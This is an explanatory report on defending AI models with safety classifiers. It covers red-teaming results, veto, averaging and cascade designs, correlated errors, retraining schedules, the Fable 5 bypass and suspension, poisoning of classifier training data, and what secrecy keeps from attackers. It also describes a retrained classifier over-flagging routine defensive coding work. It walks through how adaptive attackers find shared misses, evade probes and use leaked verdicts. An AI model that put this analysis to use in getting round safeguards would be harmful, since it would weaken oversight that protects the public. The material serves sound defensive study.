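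Known techniques are also the ones that developers, including Anthropic, have had the best opportunity to train against. Timm and colleagues adapted the ones they used partly because companies quickly block prompts that have circulated widely. A system that resists all 67 techniques has learned from past attacks. That is valuable, and two of the four companies had apparently not managed it, but an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that the training data left out.

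In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers that ran from April to September. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, for 24 pairs in total. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

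Part of this gap reflects how little the humans had found. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's automated system, Anvil, describes one bounty in which testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. They found none for the other four, so almost any jailbreak from an automated system would have beaten them there. The score of 23 out of 24 is therefore strong evidence that Anvil is better than bounty hunters, but weaker evidence about how severe its jailbreaks were.

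Still, those months overlapped with FAR.AI's tests, which found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any Claude model. Both results can be right because they come from different attackers. Anvil also got past Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 task and model combinations it tried, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each.

Results can also go out of date quickly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used automated attacks on whole models across ten categories of harm, many of which the classifiers don't cover. It recorded 1,315 harmful responses from Claude Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. Fable 5.1, a minor update, gave 1,282 with only half as many types of attack. The study concludes that a test result applies only to the version and category tested. It counted individual harmful responses, so its figure of 620 for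 Fable 5 is consistent with another study finding no universal jailbreak for that model.

### What it means to say that a classifier held

A claim that a classifier held up means little unless we know who attacked it and how much time or money they used. The production system held up against bounty participants who worked a combined 1,736 hours. Claude Fable 5 held up against an attacker who recombines published techniques and gives up before spending about $14,000. Neither result implies the other, and neither shows that the system would hold up against a patient expert with an automated search.

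A description of a test should also state what access the attacker had. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government red-teamers have tested the company's systems at various stages of development, with direct access to classifier scores. They are likely to find weaknesses that a customer who sees only verdicts would miss, so a jailbreak they found in a week might take an ordinary user far longer.

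Money is a better unit than hours or queries for comparing such attackers because it can cover both labour and computing, but it is still a rough measure. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its toolkit, and they leave out the value of the attacker's time and the risk of getting caught. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so their price is for a detailed response that may be wrong.

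Whether $14,000 is expensive also depends on the attacker. It would stop almost anyone acting on a whim, but an organisation that can afford a laboratory could easily pay it. And if another company's model can give the same help and costs $58 to break, strong classifiers on Claude mainly change which model the attacker uses.

According to the Institute, Anthropic designed constitutional classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with limited time and smaller query budgets. The classifiers have a good record against such attackers, which has probably improved since 2025, and false alarms have become much rarer. Skilled teams with automated tools have bypassed the classifiers, and tools like Anvil reduce the skill required. Anthropic promises in its roadmap to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future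 attackers".

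## Combining several classifiers

Since every classifier misses some harmful text, developers often use several and hope that they miss different things. How much this helps depends on how the system combines their scores and how often the classifiers make the same mistakes.

### Vetoes, averages and cascades

The simplest way to combine classifiers is a veto, where any one of them can block a response. Anthropic's original pairing of an input classifier with an output classifier worked this way. A harmful response gets through only if every classifier misses it. If three classifiers each miss 10% of harmful responses and their errors are independent, 0.1% of harmful responses get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

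Now suppose that 30% of each classifier's misses are responses that all three miss, perhaps because none of the training data contained anything like them. These shared misses are 3% of all harmful responses. Each classifier misses another 7%, and if those errors are independent, all three miss the same response only about 0.04% of the time. The joint miss rate is therefore about 3%, thirty times what it would be if all the errors were independent. Adding more classifiers that share these misses would not bring the rate below 3%.

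Letting any classifier veto a conversation also increases false alarms. If three classifiers each block 0.1% of harmless conversations, and they block different ones, together they block about 0.3%. To bring the total back to 0.1%, the developer has to raise the thresholds, which makes each classifier miss more. If each classifier's miss rate rose from 10% to 15% (a made-up figure), the joint miss rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.34%, assuming independent errors. That is still far below the 10% miss rate of a single classifier. Shared errors are an advantage for false alarms, because three classifiers that block the same harmless conversations block no more of them in total than one does.

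An averaging system compares the average of the classifiers' scores with a single threshold, so several moderate scores can be enough to block a response. A response that scores 0.6 on each of three classifiers would pass a veto with thresholds of 0.7, but an averaging system with a threshold of 0.5 would block it. Averaging fails when one classifier is right and the others outweigh it. Scores of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.2 average 0.48, so the system allows a response that the veto would have stopped. An attacker therefore doesn't have to fool every classifier, as long as the average stays below the threshold.

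In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute reads every response and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that uses more. The basic version blocks a response only if both classifiers flag it, so it misses more harmful responses and blocks fewer harmless ones than either classifier would alone, the opposite of a veto. The table shows results for two classifiers, assuming that their errors are independent and that each misses 10% of harmful responses and flags 1% of harmless ones.

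| Design | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 10% | 1% |
| Veto | 1% | 1.99% |
| Cascade | 19% | 0.01% |

Developers wouldn't run a cascade with these settings. Escalating a response doesn't refuse it, so they can set the first classifier to escalate far more responses. If it escalated 10% of harmless responses and missed only 1% of harmful ones, the cascade would miss 10.9% of harmful responses and raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones.

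The strong classifier only checks what the weaker one escalates, so in the last example, even a perfect second stage would not catch the 1% that the first stage missed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied cascades of input classifiers for biological weapons. A cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, apparently because the first stage screened out harmless prompts that the second would have blocked by mistake. But they warned that this might not hold against adaptive attackers, who may find it easier to fool the weaker classifier.

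The first stage of a cascade can also block the most obvious cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Google DeepMind, in which input classifiers look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. It sent about 8% of prompts to the language model and made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

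### How often classifiers fail together

For two classifiers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of harmful texts that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula to show what a veto gains from a second member. If both miss rates are 10% and ρ is 0, the two classifiers miss 1% together. If ρ is 0.3, they miss 3.7%. The second classifier still helps, but the harmful text that gets through has nearly quadrupled.

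Independent errors are hard to obtain from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A developer who picks the best available models may therefore be picking models that tend to make the same errors.

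Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to voting. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. No number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On one set of sentences, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another, the best judge beat the majority by 84.2% to 77.7%. These judges were not safety classifiers, so the value of φ may not carry over, but the formula shows how quickly additional votes lose their value.

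Nobody was trying to fool Kohli's judges, whereas an attacker looks for the mistakes that classifiers share. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) found this in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, an early study of combined defences for image classifiers. They combined three detectors of tampered images, any of which could block an image. To get past all three, an attacker who knew the whole system had to alter an image by a distance of 0.18, about 60% more than the 0.11 needed with no detector, but a person still could not see the change.

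Transfer between the detectors helps explain why the gain was small. More than 90% of the images designed to fool either of two detectors also fooled the third, so the third added little protection against them. In the other direction, the figure was only about 20%. He et al. concluded that combining weak defences does not make a strong one. Their attacker had full access to the detectors, so the experiment is better evidence of shared mistakes than of how hard those mistakes are to find in an isolated system.

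Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a comparable test on language models, placing seven safeguards around a small, older open model. Some filtered the prompt, some changed how the model generated its answer, and the strongest, a guard model, checked both prompts and responses. They attacked each safeguard separately, then the combined system.

The separate results for the six safeguards other than the guard model implied that attacks would get past all six on 47% of harmful requests, but the actual figure was 57%. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so combining them helped, but by less than half as much as predicted. With the guard model included, attacks succeeded on 2% of requests, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference too small for the experiment to resolve.

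False alarms were also more frequent than the separate tests implied. When the safeguards were tested separately on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, at least one safeguard refused 60 of them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused separately. Components that changed the model's answer also changed the text that other components evaluated, so the formula for two independent classifiers reading the same text no longer applied.

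Alotaibi and Ahmed traced much of the overlap in misses to the requests themselves. It was easy to get the model to answer some of them no matter which safeguard was in place, and controlling for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards. On a second model, with stronger safety training, it removed only 34%. Developers therefore can't assume that two classifiers that work differently will make independent errors. They have to measure how much the errors overlap, and measure it again when they change the model.

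### Anthropic's probe and external classifier

Anthropic's production system of January 2026 is a cascade that also averages scores. The first stage is a linear probe that reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. The second stage is an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the text of the exchange.

At token t, the probe's score is

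s = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The probe is therefore a linear classifier, like the spam filters that were so easy to evade. But a spammer could add any word they liked, whereas a user can change the activations only indirectly, by changing the prompt, and can't see the result.

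One token can produce a misleadingly high score, so the system uses a running average that favours recent tokens. The probe must judge a response in progress, but each training label describes a whole exchange. A harmful response may open with the same sentences as a harmless one, and an ordinary training method would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored highest. The probe could then score the harmless opening low and raise its score when the harmful part appeared.

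The probe adds almost no computation because the guarded model has to compute the activations anyway. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, reading all of them takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small external model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teaming. All three were exchange classifiers, set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat one about a third the size. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier worked substantially better than either alone, while averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly.

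The reason seems to be that the probe makes different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the jailbreak attempts by suspiciousness less similarly than the two external classifiers did. Both external classifiers are language models that read the exchange, while the probe, trained on the same kind of data, reads the guarded model's activations. The guarded model has to work out what a disguised question means in order to answer it, so its activations may reflect the real subject even when an external classifier misses it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

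The comparison has some weaknesses. Agreement between rankings is only a rough guide to how often two classifiers miss the same exchange. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each average using the same exchanges on which they tested it. This probably mattered little for the average of the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

A more serious limitation is that the jailbreaks were static. Nobody could revise one after the ensemble blocked it, so the test doesn't show whether an adaptive attacker could find exchanges that both classifiers miss. The later bounty on the production system did let attackers revise their attempts, but it didn't measure the ensemble's contribution separately from that of the rest of the system.

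Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its final output. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests suggest that developers can't assume a probe is robust just because it reads these representations. On one model, a probe on a single layer blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of 100 prompts from an attacker who knew the probe. On the other model, it blocked 49% of such attacker prompts. Anthropic's probe may hold up far better, because it reads every layer of a much stronger model and outsiders can't see its scores.

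### How the production system decides

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier built from Haiku 4.5 and computes

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Each z is a logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which is 0 when the score s is 0.5 and grows without limit as s approaches 1. Suppose the probe gives 0.60 and the external classifier gives 0.95. Their logits are about 0.41 and 2.94, and the weighted sum is 1.55, which corresponds to a score of 0.82. With a made-up blocking threshold of 0.5, the system would block this exchange. If the probe gave 0.90 and the external classifier gave 0.05, the weighted sum would be −0.12, which corresponds to a score of 0.47, and the exchange would pass.

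Once the system has escalated an exchange, either classifier's score can override the other's. But if the probe scores an exchange 0.02, the system doesn't escalate it, so the external classifier never runs, even if it would have scored the exchange 0.99.

In the month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage and was the only check on the other 94.5%. The whole system flagged only one exchange in 2,000, so the second stage cleared roughly 109 of every 110 it received. Refusing 5.5% of ordinary traffic would be intolerable, but sending it to a second stage affects users very little.

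We can reconstruct most of the saving in compute from a formula that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give for the cost of a cascade:

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of compute each stage uses on one exchange, and f is the fraction of traffic escalated. The first stage of Anthropic's previous two-stage version used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. That version therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on everything. With a probe as the first stage, c₁ is almost zero and f is 0.055, so the total falls to about 0.055. This is a reduction of nearly eight times, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

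The production system used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier Anthropic had tested earlier. A newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient pipeline, rather than the cascade, accounted for a factor of three of this reduction. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.

This saving can also improve security, because a company can afford to run a cheap safeguard on all its traffic or spend the money on a stronger second stage.

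### Several fixed classifiers make one fixed classifier

However a developer combines fixed classifiers, the result is also fixed if the rule for combining them doesn't change. A veto with three classifiers blocks when

max(s₁ − t₁, s₂ − t₂, s₃ − t₃) ≥ 0

The left side is a single number that depends only on the text, so the three classifiers together are equivalent to one classifier with a threshold of zero. A weighted average is also a single score, and a cascade is a fixed rule for choosing which score to use.

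If the thresholds stay the same, a veto misses only the texts that all its members miss. It therefore can't miss more texts than any single member does, and it usually misses far fewer. Averages and cascades don't guarantee this, but developers choose weights and thresholds that reduce misses for a given rate of false alarms.

An attacker then has fewer mistakes to find, so finding one takes longer. Suppose the combination cuts each independent try's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The attacker now needs about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, up from 3,000. At five cents a try (another made-up figure), the cost rises from $150 to $15,000. That would stop many people, but a persistent attacker can expect to find a miss eventually because the system is still fixed.

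McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, tested a pipeline in which either an input or an output classifier could block a request. It stopped an earlier attack completely, but a new one succeeded on 71% of harmful requests. They still recommend using several layers, because even this pipeline gave partial protection. They also advise developers to hide which layer blocked a request and to restrict access to the classifiers themselves. A company should not release a safeguard, or a closely related one, as a downloadable model or a separate moderation service, since attackers could practise on it.

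McKenzie and colleagues also recommend making safeguards meaningfully different from the models an attacker can obtain. A developer could train a classifier on proprietary data or build it from an unpublished model. This should make attacks developed on the attacker's practice model less likely to transfer, but the developer's own classifiers could still share most of their misses if they were built from the same unpublished model and trained on the same proprietary data.

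Wording that fools the input classifier might also fool an exchange classifier, since both read the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues worried about this, so they used an output classifier that did not see the prompt. A developer could use an output classifier and an exchange classifier together, so that an attacker would need a response that looks harmless both with and without its prompt. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but tested the exchange classifier alone because it was simpler. Adding an output classifier would also add false alarms, and nobody has yet shown that the extra protection would be worth them.

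## Retraining: how often and on what

Retraining can stop a jailbreak that works against a fixed classifier, but attackers then look for another, so the value of retraining depends partly on whether defenders can retrain faster than attackers find new jailbreaks.

### How long a system stays exposed

Suppose attackers need time B to find a new universal jailbreak, and the developer needs time L to notice it, retrain the classifier and deploy the new version. Each cycle lasts B + L, and a working jailbreak exists during the L part of it. The system is therefore exposed for a fraction

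L / (B + L)

of the time. If B is 30 days, an L of 18 days gives 37.5% and an L of 2 days gives about 6%. Making jailbreaks harder to find also helps, but less than one might hope. Doubling B to 60 days while L stays at 18 only brings exposure down to 23%. If the developer never retrains, L has no end and the fraction approaches 100%.

The model is optimistic, partly because it assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak. If the developer fixes nine in ten in two days but takes 180 days to discover the tenth, the average L is 19.8 days and exposure is about 40%. A few jailbreaks that go unnoticed for months can therefore affect exposure more than how quickly the developer fixes the rest.

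It also assumes a single search. Suppose ten attackers work separately, each finds different jailbreaks, and the developer fixes each one in two days. At least one jailbreak then works about 48% of the time (1 − (30/32)¹⁰). The last assumption is that every attack stops working when the developer deploys the new classifier. If, half the time, attackers can repair the old jailbreak in one day, the average B drops from 30 days to 15.5, and exposure with an L of two days rises from 6% to 11%.

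How much harm a period of exposure allows depends on how long the attacker needs the model. If each jailbreak lasts two days, someone who needs a jailbroken model for months of work is set back a lot, but someone who needs one answer can get it in the first hour.

### On a schedule, or after an attack

A monthly schedule would give an L of roughly 18 days. If a jailbreak appears at a random time, the next update is 15 days away on average, and training and testing might take another three. A team that starts work as soon as it learns of an attack avoids the 15-day wait.

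*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers every week or month, as its user chooses, and adds what it finds to its knowledge bases. It can keep up with published attacks, but not with jailbreaks that people find and keep secret.

Retraining does not help if the new training data has the same gaps as the old. When a developer retrains on new but similar examples, the decision boundary shifts a little and some texts near it are classified differently. But a text that the old version allowed because nothing in its training data resembled it will probably get through again. Attacks transfer from the old version to the new one for the same reason they transfer between separate classifiers trained on similar data.

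Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, provide unusually direct evidence of this. They followed a small classifier made by Sangfor, a Chinese security company, through six retrainings. It judges either a request alone or a request together with its response. Each retraining added examples of one new threat that the previous version had let through or misjudged. Three of the threats were harmful topics and three were ways of disguising a request, called A, B and C here. The scores are F1 scores, which count both kinds of mistake:

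F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false alarms)

A score of 100% means no mistakes.

| Version | Threat added to the training data | F1, territorial misinformation | F1, gambling | F1, disguise C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 21.6% | 52.4% | 58.0% |
| 1 | disguise A | 24.6% | 58.1% | 57.4% |
| 2 | territorial misinformation | 99.0% | 55.5% | 62.9% |
| 3 | misinformation about physical harm | 98.9% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
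| 4 | gambling | 99.4% | 98.6% | 66.6% |
| 5 | disguise B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 68.7% |
| 6 | disguise C | 99.1% | 98.2% | 97.0% |

The threats a developer trains on evidently matter much more than how often the developer retrains. Five retrainings on other threats raised the score for disguise C by about 11 points, and one retraining on C itself raised it by another 28. An extra training stage for version 5 improved its score on every threat it had already learned but lowered its score on disguise C from 73% to 69%.

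### Learning an attack from a few examples

Developers rarely have many examples of a new attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one is enough. They started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at different harmful requests. They then retrained an input classifier on these together with harmless queries.

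After retraining, new attempts using the same strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and attempts using modified versions succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. Much of the improvement came from the imitations, since retraining on the examples alone left an average success rate of 12%, compared with 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

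The smaller reduction is more relevant because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working will try to modify it. Even that figure may overstate how well the method works, since Peng and colleagues chose the modifications in advance and nobody could revise an attack after testing it against the retrained classifier. They also assumed that another check would identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, so they measured how well a classifier learns from a known attack but not how long it takes to notice one.

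Sangfor's system does something similar in production. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples in five hours and check them in three, and training takes six. The total is 16 hours, or 24 when the classifier needs the extra training stage, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. These figures exclude the time the threat went unnoticed before staff began to confirm it.

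About half of the new examples are harmless, and they seem to be as important as the harmful ones. Retraining can reduce both missed harmful requests and false alarms. For gambling requests, it raised the share of harmful ones caught from 43% to 99% and cut false alarms on harmless ones from 18% to 1.5%. With disguise B, the original problem was overblocking. The classifier blocked 67% of harmless requests written in that style before retraining and under 2% afterwards.

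Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help. The exception, an attack in a language with little training data, still worked after two rounds of retraining, apparently because the models that generate the examples were also weak in that language.

Automating the discovery of new attacks is harder. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents an input classifier that flags prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. In its own tests on ten jailbreak methods, it flagged 96% of the new attacks and blocked all of them after a median of two updates. When Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's threats, it never flagged either kind of misinformation, because those prompts looked like ordinary traffic. They were testing a rival to their own system, but the explanation is convincing, since a detector of unusual prompts will miss harmful ones that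 look ordinary.

Peng and colleagues say that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm and the attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to fix the weakness. They warn that it may not be enough by itself when a single output could cause great damage.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a leading model, on 9 June 2026, and it came off the market later that month because of a dispute over one bypass of its safeguards. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners could use because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards, including classifiers that look for harmful requests and outputs, were meant to withhold those abilities from everyone else.

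Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive then raised the finding with US officials on 11 June. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw its models. Within hours, export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

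The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The 18 days between the order and its removal also included negotiations and a review of the evidence, so they are at most an upper limit on the retraining time. Nobody could use the model during those days, so it was not exposed to attack. Withdrawing a model is a third option that the formula leaves out, and it is disruptive when the model has reached hundreds of millions of people, as this one had by Anthropic's count.

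Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic argued that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company.

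Officials disagreed and maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous abilities. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's response. The source said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it "as isolated".

Outside specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, read the research at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the requests ordinary defensive ones and wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of practitioners signed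 an open letter against the controls. The number of signatories is weaker evidence than it might be, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the research.

The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence in the dispute, because anyone with access to the report can repeat it. If Haiku 4.5 can produce the same code, an attacker gained little from getting it from Fable 5. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers asked for, not what a more ambitious user could have obtained by the same route, which is presumably what worried the officials. Anthropic says the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

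Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos.

A 99% block rate also offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, which, if true, is more reassuring than the block rate.

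### How a safety margin absorbs a jailbreak

Anthropic called the bypass minor mainly because it only let through requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier blocks everything scoring 0.5 or more, ordinary security questions score between 0.5 and 0.7, and truly dangerous requests score at least 0.9 (made-up figures). A disguise that lowers every score by 0.3 gets the security questions through, but the dangerous requests still score at least 0.6 and stay blocked. To get any of those through, the attacker would need to lower scores by more than 0.4.

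The margin protects well against disguises that lower scores by small amounts. It protects much less against a universal jailbreak, which could make a dangerous request look completely innocent and so cross the margin however wide it was.

A developer that receives many reports also has to decide which ones justify an urgent update. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. A jailbreak that let a model find the software flaw Log4Shell would have scored much higher in December 2021 than today, when every scanner detects it.

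On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably score 0. But the scale would not have settled the argument with the government, because the two sides disagreed about that first criterion. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main channels for reports around the clock. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. These steps reduce the part of L that faster training can't reduce.

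The biology classifier needed retraining to narrow its margin. Before releasing the new version on 7 August, Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company on the new rules and checked that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. With a narrower margin, a disguised harmful request is more likely to get past the classifier, so an update like this one needs at least as much testing against attackers as one that tightens the rules.

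### Old test scores and new traffic

An unchanged classifier can become less accurate because the material it classifies changes. Researchers have studied this most closely in malware detectors. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examines three Android malware detectors using 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. It argues that two common errors in experimental design had inflated the field's published F1 scores, which had reached 99%.

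Randomly splitting apps from several years into training and test sets is an error because the detector trains on some apps that are newer than those in its test. Its training data then includes the tricks it is supposed to detect as new, which would be impossible for a real detector. A fair test trains the detector on older apps and measures how its accuracy declines over the following months.

The other error is testing on an unrealistic proportion of malicious apps. Take a detector that catches 90% of malware and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless apps. If half of the test apps are malicious, its F1 score is 94%. If one in a hundred is malicious, its score drops to 62%, because false alarms outnumber correct detections. Harmful requests to a chatbot are much rarer than one in a hundred, so an F1 score from a balanced test can make a classifier look far more usable than it is.

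Retraining slows the decline but may not stop it. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. Developers of output classifiers can use the same method by testing each version on attacks that first appeared after they collected its training data.

### When attackers supply the training data

The obvious source of fresh examples is what users send, but some users are attackers. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, misfile 36% of legitimate messages, enough that they considered the filter unusable. The attack messages were extremely long, so they made up more than 1% of the training text.

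Such an attack harms security as well as convenience. A company whose classifier blocks a third of harmless traffic has to raise the threshold or switch the classifier off, and either choice lets more harmful text through.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures each message's effect before the filter learns from it. They trained small filters with and without the message and compared their mistakes on 50 other messages. Every broad attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two perfectly in this preliminary trial. The defence failed against attacks aimed at one particular future email, because their effects don't appear in a general test.

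Poisoned training data is still a problem in the era of language models. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) corrupted 1% of the training data for an input classifier that learned by rapid response. The classifier then flagged up to 100% of chosen kinds of harmless prompt and missed up to 96% of jailbreaks. They tested an openly available classifier, not a company's production system, but they note that Anthropic's safeguards also use rapid response.

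Anthropic's training method limits attackers' opportunity to poison the training data, since most of its examples come from written rules and hired contractors. But a developer that wants to patch a real attack has to learn something from what the attacker did. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat before retraining starts, and Ming and colleagues say they accept the delay because it makes the system harder to poison.

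### What an update should pass before release

Sangfor automatically releases a new version if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier threat. If the score on the new threat is below 90%, the system generates new training data. Versions in between get the extra training stage. Each version trains from the same starting model on all the data kept so far, so the company can discard a bad version without lasting effects.

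This structure is sensible, but its standard is too loose for weapons. On a balanced test, an F1 score of 95% allows 5% misses along with 5% false alarms, compared with the 0.1% that Anthropic aims for. The five-point allowance also applies to each round separately, so small losses could add up. That didn't happen in Sangfor's six rounds, but a developer could rule it out by comparing each new version with the best earlier score.

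Stricter standards require larger tests. To be 95% confident that a patch misses fewer than one attempt in 100, a developer needs about 300 varied attempts without a single miss. Checking that the false alarm rate has not doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% requires a larger sample. In 2,000 harmless conversations, the expected number of false alarms rises only from two to four, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 20,000, it rises from 20 to 40, which is large enough to distinguish from chance.

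The attack attempts should include variants not used in training, and the harmless conversations should be recent and include the topics closest to the boundary. The retrained version of Hidost, the malware detector, would have passed a test limited to attacks, despite its many false alarms. The developer should also measure how each batch of user-supplied examples changes the classifier's behavior, including on narrow subjects where poisoning could go unnoticed.

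None of this replaces red-teamers who attack the new version and adapt to it, but their work takes time. With B at 30 days, adding two weeks of red-teaming to a two-day repair raises exposure from 6% to 35%. For an urgent patch, it is therefore probably better to run the automatic tests, release the new version and let the red-teamers continue afterwards, with the previous version ready to restore. An update that only loosens the rules doesn't fix any open jailbreak, so it can wait until the red-teamers have finished.

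## Secrecy: hiding the classifier and hiding its verdicts

Retraining removes a classifier's mistake after someone has found it. Developers can also make mistakes harder to find by keeping information from attackers. Some kinds of information are much more worth hiding than others.

| What the developer hides | What the attacker loses | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A list of what the classifier should block | Most of the list, since it follows common ideas of harm |
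| Training data | Material for training a close copy | Verdicts, which can label the attacker's own examples |
| Parameters | A way to calculate useful changes and test them in private | How the classifier treats each text it receives |
| Score | Knowledge of how close a failed attempt came | Which side of the boundary it was on |
| Layer that blocked | Knowledge of which safeguard to work on | Differences in the timing and form of refusals |
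| Verdict | The feedback that guides a search | Whether an answer arrives, and how good it is |

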